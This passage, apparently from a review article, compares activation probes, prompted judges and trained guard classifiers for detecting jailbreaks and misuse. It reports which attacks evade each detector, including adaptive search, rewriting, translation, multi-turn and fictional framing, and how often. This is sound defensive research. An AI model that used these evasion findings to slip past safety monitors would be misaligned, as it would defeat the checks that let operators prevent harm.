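$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The stated weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions and 5 for missed attacks. Flagging one more ordinary request in 100 therefore counts as much as missing ten more attacks in 100 from one of the attack sets. The weight for ordinary requests is large because real attacks are rare. The same formula, applied to separate validation data, determined each probe's threshold.

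The table gives the weighted error and some of the rates used to calculate it, all in percent. The selected probe averages scores over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version that uses the same trained weights but takes the highest single-token scores, as MultiMax does.

| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks told as stories missed | Weighted error |
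|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Selected probe with MultiMax scoring | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 2.50 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Plain attention probe | 0.3 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
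| Mean linear probe | 1.1 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

In the paper's table, the probe with MultiMax scoring beat only one of the language models, Flash Lite. Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than every probe. The paper nevertheless claims in its text that the MultiMax probe outperforms all the language models.

Results varied widely by type of attack, which the totals don't show. The selected probe missed about half as many long attacks as Flash did. These attacks placed a harmful request before, after or among the files of large code collections. The probe also did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, which the researchers made by applying published tricks to harmful requests.

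The selected probe did much worse on attacks told as stories, missing 42.5% of them, compared with 20.7% for Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these attacks by turning each request into a narrative, and an automated grader checked that the answers were still harmful. The probe also missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash.

The results on harmless requests were also mixed. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, more than Flash did. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 7,000 false alarms, which is far too many for a detector that blocks requests on its own but may be acceptable for one that only escalates them.

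### How far the ranking depends on the weights

The published totals do not follow from the stated weights. For Flash, the individual error rates give the published figure only if each of the five miss rates has a weight of 2 instead of 5:

$$\frac{50(0.25 + 0.74) + 2(14.09 + 19.67) + 2(8.58 + 6.06 + 13.51 + 8.74 + 20.65)}{114} = 2.04$$

The same correction reproduces the totals for the other detectors in the table, apart from rounding. With the paper's stated weights, the weighted error would be 3.1% for Flash, 4.2% for the selected probe, 6.7% for Flash Lite and 12.3% for the mean linear probe. The order of these four would not change, but the probe with MultiMax scoring (3.6%) would now have a lower error than Pro (4.2%). Flash would still have a lower error than every probe.

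Giving misses less weight changes the result more. Kramár and colleagues increased the weight on misses fivefold after finding that the detectors missed too many attacks. With the original weighting, the selected probe had a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

This is partly because the probes had adjustable thresholds, which the researchers reset to suit each weighting, whereas the judges gave fixed yes-or-no verdicts. With the new thresholds, the probes flagged less, and the selected probe missed nearly 70% of the attacks told as stories. The plain attention probe tied with Pro at 0.94% even though it missed 92% of long attacks. The separate rates are therefore much more useful than the total to an operator who cares about a particular kind of attack.

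The differences between the best probes and judges may also be partly due to chance. The researchers kept the best of 100 training runs for each kind of probe, and another 100 could have produced a better or worse one. The error bars for probes reflect this uncertainty, while those for judges reflect the limited number of test cases. Most of the options they compared have wide, overlapping error bars, and they tested for significant differences only between probes.

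Another limitation is that all the text-based competitors were prompted judges, so the results don't establish how a probe compares with a trained guard in this field. In Anthropic's earlier tests, trained classifiers beat prompted judges built on a larger model. A guard trained on the same 3,175 examples as the probes might have done better than Flash, or it might have learned too little from so few examples.

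### Sending only uncertain cases to a judge

Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining methods. Their system passes a request if the probe's score is at or below one threshold, $\tau_1$, flags it if the score is at or above a second, $\tau_2$, and sends anything in between to a prompted judge. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can clear an exchange on its own but can't block one until the guard has also scored it.

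Combining the selected probe with Flash gave a lower error than either alone. The best version sent about 8% of requests to Flash, although an appendix says about 3%. The combination did better than Flash even at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every request. Kramár and colleagues compared thresholds on the test data, so the gain may be smaller on new requests.

The combination with Flash also did better than the combination with Pro at every cost they examined. Pro made fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, and its combined error was no lower despite its higher price.

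### The size of the model behind the detector

Anthropic's test compared a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with guards built on smaller models, so it varied both access to the protected model's activations and model size. If the probe beats a small guard, the reason could be that the protected model's activations are especially informative, or that a larger model understood more of the text.

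This hardly matters to an operator who only wants the best detector for a given amount of compute, because the probe benefits from the protected model's size while adding almost no compute. But it matters for the claim that activations reveal something about misuse that text does not.

The 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues provides the best evidence on this question. They compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes from the same model family, including one as large as the protected model. The task was to detect prompts asking for help with biological weapons. The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test cases included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 red-teaming prompts that had led to harmful replies. The researchers scored the detectors with the logarithmic version of the AUC, which gives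 more weight to strict thresholds.

The next table gives each method's compute as a share of the compute used to run the protected model. The figures for the probes and the single retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

| Detector | Added cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier as large as the protected model | 100% | Best |
| Protected model with its last layer retrained | About 4% | Similar to a guard costing 25% |
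| Probe with a moving average | About 0.1% | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the average activation | About 0.1% | Worse than a guard costing 0.6% |

When the models were the same size, the text classifier clearly beat the probe. Access to the protected model's activations did not make up for the probe's simplicity. The probe did beat the smallest guards, plausibly because the model behind it was larger.

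Results for the detector with the retrained layer also suggest that model size matters. On examples similar to the training data, its loss was much higher than that of fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. It still handled unfamiliar jailbreaks well, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute to the larger model it is built on.

The 2026 probe may not have the same weakness. It used all layers and a better training loss, and nearly matched a guard built on a commercial model. But we don't know how much smaller that guard was, because the sizes of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are not public. Small guards might also become the better option if they were trained for longer or on a larger model's outputs, according to the 2025 study.

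A clean test would use a large and a small model, and build both a probe and a fully trained text classifier on each. All four detectors would need the same training data and labels, and the same false positive rate on harmless requests close to the topic. Comparing the two detectors on the large model would show the effect of the method, and comparing the two probes would show the effect of model size.

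To test whether it matters that the activations come from the protected model itself, the comparisons would also need a probe on a different model of the same size, given the same conversations. If that probe did just as well, the advantage would come from having a large model process the text. That would not be surprising, because these tasks don't involve predicting the protected model's own behaviour.

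Anthropic already had one of the necessary detectors, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that the probe used. This classifier supplied the probe's soft labels, but the baselines in the comparison were the two smaller guards. Comparing the probe with this classifier would have held model size constant.

Google DeepMind's test does include such a pair, because Flash was both the protected model and one of the judges. Flash classified the text somewhat better than the probes classified its activations, at least with the weights in the main table. The pair still differs in training, since the probes learned from labelled attacks and Flash received only instructions. The selected probe did better than Flash Lite, but that lead could again come from the larger model whose activations the probe reads.

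### Detectors in use in late 2026

Anthropic still used a probe and a guard together in September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1. The model is the generally available version of Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe screens all traffic to protect against cyber misuse and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then determines whether to block the conversation, using the probe's result as one input.

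The probe's task in this system is easier than in the January tests. It has to find conversations about cybersecurity, while most of the separation of attackers from defenders happens in the later decision. A probe that responds mainly to the topic could screen well even if it were poor at detecting intent.

On most interfaces, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless requests. It chose a wide safety margin because of the more capable model's abilities, and describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

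Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The figures count all blocks, so they don't show how many of the requests now allowed were harmless. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests, while the newer Opus 5 answers those about biology. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the new system card, describes the cybersecurity safeguards as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

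Kramár and colleagues reported in January that their findings had informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They did not publish the probes' thresholds or error rates. They caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

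## Comparisons on open-weight models under attack

Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared their detectors on fixed collections of attacks. With an open-weight model, researchers can also search automatically for prompts that get past a particular detector, and this can reverse the result. In a May 2026 survey, a detector based on hidden states was the strongest defence. In an August 2026 study, a probe stopped none of the attacks adapted to it, while a guard stopped nearly all of them.

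### Strong results against existing attacks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five defences on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 13 published jailbreak methods and 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. If an attack's success rate is $\alpha$ without a defence and $\alpha_d$ with it, their score for the defence is

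$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

A score of 100% means the defence stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Two of the five defences, Llama Guard and one the survey calls Hidden State Guard, were detectors. The table gives their percentage scores for six of the attacks.

| Attack | Hidden State Guard, Mistral | Llama Guard, Mistral | Hidden State Guard, Llama 3 | Llama Guard, Llama 3 |
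|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for added text | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 96.2 | 24.5 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| Persuasion | 100.0 | 33.4 | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Ciphers | 100.0 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| Translation | 20.3 | 87.4 | 48.9 | 72.3 |
| Build-up over several turns | 31.8 | 21.2 | 45.5 | 51.6 |

Hidden State Guard reduced the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks to nearly zero. (The survey's text gives the count as nine of eleven, but its table lists 13 attacks.) The exceptions were translation and the attack that builds up over several turns. The multi-turn attack still succeeded about half the time against Mistral.

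The method comes from *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trained simple classifiers on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The harmful examples were questions from three safety benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 95% after the first few layers. Because the two classes came from different sources, the classifiers could have relied partly on style or topic.

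Hidden State Guard may not be a probe on the protected model. Xu and colleagues list it as needing only the protected model's inputs and outputs, and they attribute its memory use to an extra pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. If the guard reads that second model's activations, its success is little evidence of how well the protected model's own activations would work as predictors. It also lacks the usual speed advantage of a probe, adding 3.2 seconds of delay compared with 0.8 for Llama Guard.

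The survey's test of harmless use was easy because it included no harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It covered mathematics, logic and ordinary questions, and neither detector noticeably reduced accuracy on these. A detector that flagged every odd-looking prompt would therefore have scored well on both parts of the evaluation. The attackers also did not design their prompts to change the activations that the detector reads, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that defences of this kind still need testing against attackers who do.

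### A probe trained on jailbreaks

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), did train its detector on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The detector, called a latent-space guardrail, is a six-layer neural network with 13.9 million parameters. It reads the final-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B just before the reply and sorts prompts into four classes, according to whether they are harmful and whether they are written plainly or like a jailbreak.

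The training data came from WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 260,000 prompts, most of them written by language models. The researchers tested the guardrail on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak's test set plus extra plain prompts. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 and with the protected model's own refusals. The guardrail blocked more harmful prompts than either, especially among jailbreaks, and cut harmful responses by more than half. However, the researchers counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as harmful, which tends to overstate jailbreak success.

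On the WildJailbreak test, the guardrail classified all 2,000 plain prompts correctly. Among the jailbreak-style prompts, it missed 163 of 2,000 harmful ones (8%) and flagged 55 of 210 harmless ones (26%).

The comparison favours the guardrail because the same process generated its training prompts and most of its test prompts, while Llama Guard 3 was a general-purpose guard used as released. A text classifier trained on WildJailbreak would have been a fairer comparison. As in the survey, no attack was adapted to the detector.

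### Attacks adapted to each detector

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training, against an attacker that knew which safeguard it faced. One safeguard was an 8-billion-parameter guard that checks both prompts and responses. Two others were linear probes on Vicuna's activations, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. They set the probes' thresholds to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

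The 100 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each one with a matching harmless request. In the first attack, an automated search tried different pieces of text around each request, favouring prompts that the safeguard let through and that made Vicuna likely to comply. In the second, another language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote the request. This attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the search.

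The table gives the results on Vicuna. The fixed attack adds the same text to every request, whatever the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Plain requests blocked | Fixed attack blocked | Adapted search blocked | Adapted search succeeds | Adapted rewriting succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 74% | 22% |
| Guard | 98% | 98% | 96% | 3% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% | 73% | 21% |
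| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 21% |

Without an attack, the middle-layer probe separated JailbreakBench's harmful requests from their harmless counterparts well, with an AUC of 0.93. But the search lowered its scores by an average of 66 points. Even the highest-scoring of 300 attacked prompts was 5 points below the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught any of them.

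The attack success rate was 3% against the guard and 73% against the probe. Replacing some of the automated grader's labels with a human annotator's raised success rates by at most six percentage points. That is much too little to explain the gap between the guard and the probe, but enough to make the small differences between the other safeguards uncertain.

The guard looks much less effective against the second attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of attempts failed with the guard in place, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate against the guard is 15% to 24%, which includes the undefended rate of 22%, so the guard may have prevented few or none of these attacks.

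The search probably did worse against the guard than the rewriting attack because it left the harmful request intact, so the guard could still read it, while the rewriting attack disguised the request. The rewriting attack used a thirtieth as many attempts as the search, so extra attempts can't explain its better results.

### Why the studies disagree

The two 2026 studies largely agree about guards. In Xu and colleagues' survey, Llama Guard stopped nearly all attacks that added text found by automated search, but at most a quarter of those in which another model rewrote the request. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard also did well against the first kind of attack and poorly against the second. The studies disagree mainly about detectors that read activations.

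Adapting the attack to the detector explains much of that conflict. Two other studies changed an attack to target an activation-based detector, with similar results. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) targeted HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a reference vector, and HiddenDetect's recall fell to nearly zero. The attack both obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

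*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a probe that detects planted instructions on Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model. At a false positive rate of 5%, an attack adapted to the probe lowered its recall from 100% to 47.5%. The same attack lowered a separate text classifier's recall only from 62.5% to 60%. Since the attack was aimed only at the probe, the result doesn't show how the text classifier would do against an attack adapted to it.

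Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted their search to both detectors, but not equally. They ran the probe on every candidate prompt. The guard took too much computation for that, so they ran it only at intervals, on the best candidates so far. Some of the guard's advantage under the search may come from this difference. An attacker with more computing power could run the guard more often.

Still, adaptation can't be the whole explanation. The middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked only 22% of prompts carrying the fixed attack, which wasn't adapted to any safeguard, while a probe trained the same way on Llama 2 7B blocked 93%. The protected model therefore matters too, and the choice of training examples, which differed between the studies, may also matter. All the models in these comparisons are small and fairly old by the standards of late 2026.

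Different false positive rates make the studies harder to compare. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, avoided this problem by setting every detector to flag 1% of harmless cases. They counted only attacks that had produced a harmful response. Even when the attacks were not adapted to the detectors, the share of harmful responses missed was high and varied by type of attack. Llama Guard 3 missed 64% to 90%, Qwen3Guard 39% to 88%, and a probe 33% to 86%.

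Of the three detectors, the probe did best against ready-made jailbreak templates and an automated search, and Qwen3Guard did best against translation and nested fictional scenes. Translation was also one of Hidden State Guard's two weak points. One plausible cause is that the probe and Hidden State Guard were both trained mainly on English examples. Adaptive attacks evaded all three detectors at least 79% of the time.

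How much this matters depends on what an attacker can test privately. Anyone can download Llama Guard and try prompts against it until one gets through, so an operator who uses a public guard is exposed in much the same way as one whose probe is known. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, this kind of search is much harder to run against a probe, because outsiders can't compute the activations.

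Aremu and colleagues propose a way to get some of the same secrecy with an open model. The operator fine-tunes the model so that its activations point in a secret, randomly chosen direction when it writes a harmful response. An attacker who knows the method but not the direction has to develop attacks on a copy that uses a different direction. This more than halved the evasion rate of adapted attacks, but unlike an ordinary probe, it requires changing the protected model.

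### Blocked prompts and prevented attacks

A high block rate can also make a detector look more useful than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. They ran every safeguard on the 800 final prompts from all their searches. The middle-layer probe blocked 514, or 64%. But nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway, because Llama 2 would have refused or given a harmless answer.

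To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the outcome of each prompt with and without the safeguard. The correlation $\phi$ between the two sets of outcomes was 0.965, where 1 would mean that the safeguard changed nothing. For a safeguard that only blocks prompts or lets them through, the correlation can be turned into the share $q$ of otherwise successful attacks that it prevents. If $s$ is the share of prompts that succeed with no safeguard, then

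$$q = \frac{(1-s)(1-\phi^2)}{1 - s(1-\phi^2)}$$

Depending on which search produced the prompts, $s$ ranged from 15% to 42%. For overall rates in that range, the formula gives a $q$ of only 4% to 6%. The probe's 514 blocks therefore prevented between 7 and 14 successful attacks.

A much cruder safeguard, which measures how unusual the tokens in a prompt are and uses no language model, did better while blocking fewer prompts. It blocked 295 of the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.520, so by the same formula it prevented between 61% and 70% of the successful attacks. An operator who ranked the two safeguards by block rate on Llama 2 would therefore choose the less effective one. This result doesn't support such filters in general, because this one blocked only 7 of the 800 prompts from the Vicuna experiment.

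The probe blocked so many prompts on Llama 2 because the search worked poorly on that model. In one run, the search found no prompt that passed the probe for 48 of the 100 requests. Without a safeguard, the attack on Llama 2 had succeeded for only one of those 48. The probe therefore mostly stopped attacks that the model's own training already stopped.

Such blocks can still help an operator find users with bad intentions. But the relevant figure for preventing harmful responses is the reduction in attack success, which Xu and colleagues' score measures.

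### The cost to harmless users

Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted how often harmless requests went unanswered, either because the safeguard blocked them or because the model refused. They used JailbreakBench's 100 matching harmless requests and 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | JailbreakBench harmless requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
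|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Guard | 26% | 35% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |

The guard and the middle-layer probe each added 18 percentage points to Vicuna's own refusal rate on JailbreakBench's matching requests, so a much stricter threshold does not explain the guard's better protection against the search, at least on that benchmark. On OR-Bench, the guard added 19 points and the probe added 9. These rates would be lower in everyday traffic.

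Llama 2 itself was the main source of refusals for harmless users. Without any safeguard, it refused 50% of the matching requests and 88% of those from OR-Bench. A detector can appear to cause few extra refusals on such a model because few answers are left to block.

The probes' thresholds gave different false-alarm rates on different collections of harmless requests. The middle-layer probe flagged 1.8% of the general instructions, close to the intended 1%, but at the same threshold it flagged 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests and 15% of those from OR-Bench. An operator who set the threshold on general instructions and then served users with more sensitive questions would get many more false alarms than expected.

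One reason may be that the scores depend on a text's source as well as on whether it is harmful. The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless text with an AUC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless requests with only 0.643. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this probe is largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, but it also separated the two harmless collections, with an AUC of 0.792.

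### Several safeguards at once

Since an attack adapted to a probe may not fool a text classifier, an operator might hope to stop it by using both. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main question was whether safeguards really do fail on different attacks. If two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts, and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

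$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, c_1 c_2, \qquad \text{where } c_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

If each lets through 20% of prompts, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 0.4. Then 4% of prompts get past both if their failures are independent, and 13.6% do if the failures have a correlation of 0.6.

The correlation between safeguards' failures is hard to measure because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the same search several times on Vicuna with no safeguard. The lists of requests that succeeded in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The most strongly correlated pair of safeguards, the two probes, had a correlation of 0.65. The experiment therefore did not show whether any pair shared a weakness beyond the fact that some requests were easy for every attack.

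The formula also assumes that both safeguards face the same prompts, but a real attacker can adapt to the combination. When the search attacked all six safeguards other than the guard at once, it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. The 57% was still higher than the 47% expected from testing them separately, which is the share of requests that succeeded against every one of the six. Using both probes together was no better than using the middle-layer probe alone.

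Adding the guard lowered the success rate to 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all seven safeguards together also refused 83% of the harmless requests from JailbreakBench and 398 of the 400 from OR-Bench.

Combined safeguards caused refusals on 23 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests where no safeguard had caused one alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these extra refusals to two safeguards that change what the model receives, one by adding a system prompt and the other by altering characters in the request. A guard and a probe that leave the conversation unchanged should not interact in this way, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack that pair.

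## How wording and format can stand in for harmful intent

A detector can do well on a benchmark without learning to recognise harm. Researchers often take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another, and the collections may differ in length, grammar and vocabulary as well as intent. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe separated two harmless collections better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had apparently learned some of these other differences.

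### How a detector learns a shortcut

Suppose a developer has 500 harmful prompts from one source and 500 harmless prompts from another. Every harmful prompt begins with "How to", as in "How to open a neighbour's front door", and no harmless one does. A detector that flags only prompts beginning with "How to" gets all 1,000 right. It also scores 100% on prompts held back from training, because they come from the same two sources, so this test doesn't reveal the problem. The detector would still flag "How to bake bread" and let through a request to explain how a burglar would open the neighbour's door.

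The opening words are a confound, a feature that correlates with the label in this dataset but isn't what the label means. A confound that a detector learns to rely on is called a shortcut. Training doesn't discourage shortcuts, because the loss depends only on how well the scores match the labels.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the danger in terms of information. If $z$ is the label and $\phi(x)$ is a surface feature of the prompt $x$, they expect a shortcut when

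$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z)$$

Wording or format can stand in for harmful intent if it predicts the label nearly as well as intent does and is easier to detect. In a correctly labelled dataset, no feature can predict the label better than intent, because intent determines the label.

Public collections of harmful prompts contain many wording cues that a detector could learn in place of harmful intent. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two of the most widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, overuse openly alarming words and stock phrases such as "without getting caught". People with bad intentions have little reason to write this way. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are also nearly identical to another prompt in the set. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of a mathematics dataset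 cut to the same size. If a test prompt has one near-copy and 80% of the prompts are used for training, there is about an 80% chance that the detector trained on the near-copy.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on which harmless prompts it is tested on. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector based on how uncertain the model's predictions are at different layers. It separated harmful prompts from routine chat requests better than from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which are closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful. One of these asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, so some of the detector's apparent errors may be defensible.

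### Wang and colleagues' experiments

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that probes learn shortcuts. They tested probes on seven open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts, using the last-layer activation at each prompt's last token. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

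They then trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three collections not used in training. Dolly's prompts are harmless, and those in HarmBench and AdvBench are harmful. The table gives the percentage classified correctly for six of the 14 combinations.

| Protected model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
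|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

The probes did far worse than guessing on the unseen harmful prompts, so they must have learned a feature that tended to give the wrong answer there. That feature may have been grammar, since the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would label most of AdvBench harmless and some of the harmless questions in Dolly harmful, which is roughly what happened. Wang and colleagues did not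 test this explanation, but they found that probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94% to 98% on familiar data for the three models tested. The features that separated the collections must therefore have been fairly simple.

Next, they tried a classifier that has no access to activations. Naive Bayes counts the words in a prompt and adds up how strongly each one points to either class:

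$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs, where $w$ is a sequence of one to three words. The method uses no information about grammar or meaning beyond these counts. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

These scores show that word counts are enough to separate the collections, but not that the probes used the same words. When two methods both score close to 100%, we can infer little from their accuracies about how each one works, and a method with 99.6% accuracy still makes less than a tenth as many errors as one with 95%. Wang and colleagues reported Naive Bayes results only on familiar data, so we don't know whether it would have failed in the same way on the unseen collections.

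### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues tested the probes more directly by having GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". A detector that responds to harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, which changed their form but kept the harmless meaning. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

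| Protected model | Harmful collection | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

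The Gemma probe still classified about three quarters of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as malicious, but only 17.3% after paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the phrasing and structure typical of the harmful collection.

Wang and colleagues identified alarming words as a second cue. The XSTest benchmark includes harmless questions with words such as "kill", like the one about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. Wang and colleagues did not test the same questions without the alarming words, so some of the false alarms might again come from the question form.

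### How far the conclusion reaches

The cleaning test has a weakness that makes the probes look worse. The cleaned test sets apparently included every prompt in each collection. MaliciousInstruct, for example, has 100 prompts, and the reported accuracies on it include 11% and 17%, which are impossible with a held-out fifth of 20 prompts. Most of the cleaned prompts were therefore probably near-copies of prompts labelled malicious in the probe's training data. A probe that had partly memorised its training prompts would make the same mistakes as one that had learned their general form, and paraphrasing would correct them in either case.

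Some of the cleaned prompts were probably strange, too. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, with "lauder clothes" given as a substitute for "launder money". It is unclear how a good detector should classify such a prompt.

Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless prompts, so a probe that labeled every unfamiliar wording harmless would have scored 100% on the paraphrasing test. The probes may have been doing this, given how many unseen harmful prompts they had labeled harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probes still flagged the reworded versions.

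The XSTest result depends heavily on training data. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a probe trained with AdvBench for its harmful examples flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and adding MaliciousInstruct raised this to 64%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78, so the added prompts seem mainly to have shifted the scores relative to the threshold.

Wang and colleagues write that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". As evidence, they report that logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the cleaned prompts as their main classifier, at roughly 23% to 30%. They also found similar failures across layers, and in models with and without instruction training. But they trained every probe on a single harmful collection and a single harmless one. The training data is therefore an obvious possible cause of the failures,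 and they did not vary it as they varied the classifier, layer and model.

More varied training data may not fully solve the problem. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites work in which classifiers' AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training.

The study also can't show whether probes are worse than text-based guards, since it trained no guard on the same prompts. Its only strong text-based competitor was a prompted judge. Wang and colleagues asked three of the protected models, without further training, whether each prompt was malicious, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they reported the judge's results only on the original prompts, which came from AdvBench and HarmBench and are so blunt that a judge could do well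 by reacting to alarming words. Results on the cleaned prompts and XSTest would have been much more informative.

### Alarming words and text-based guards

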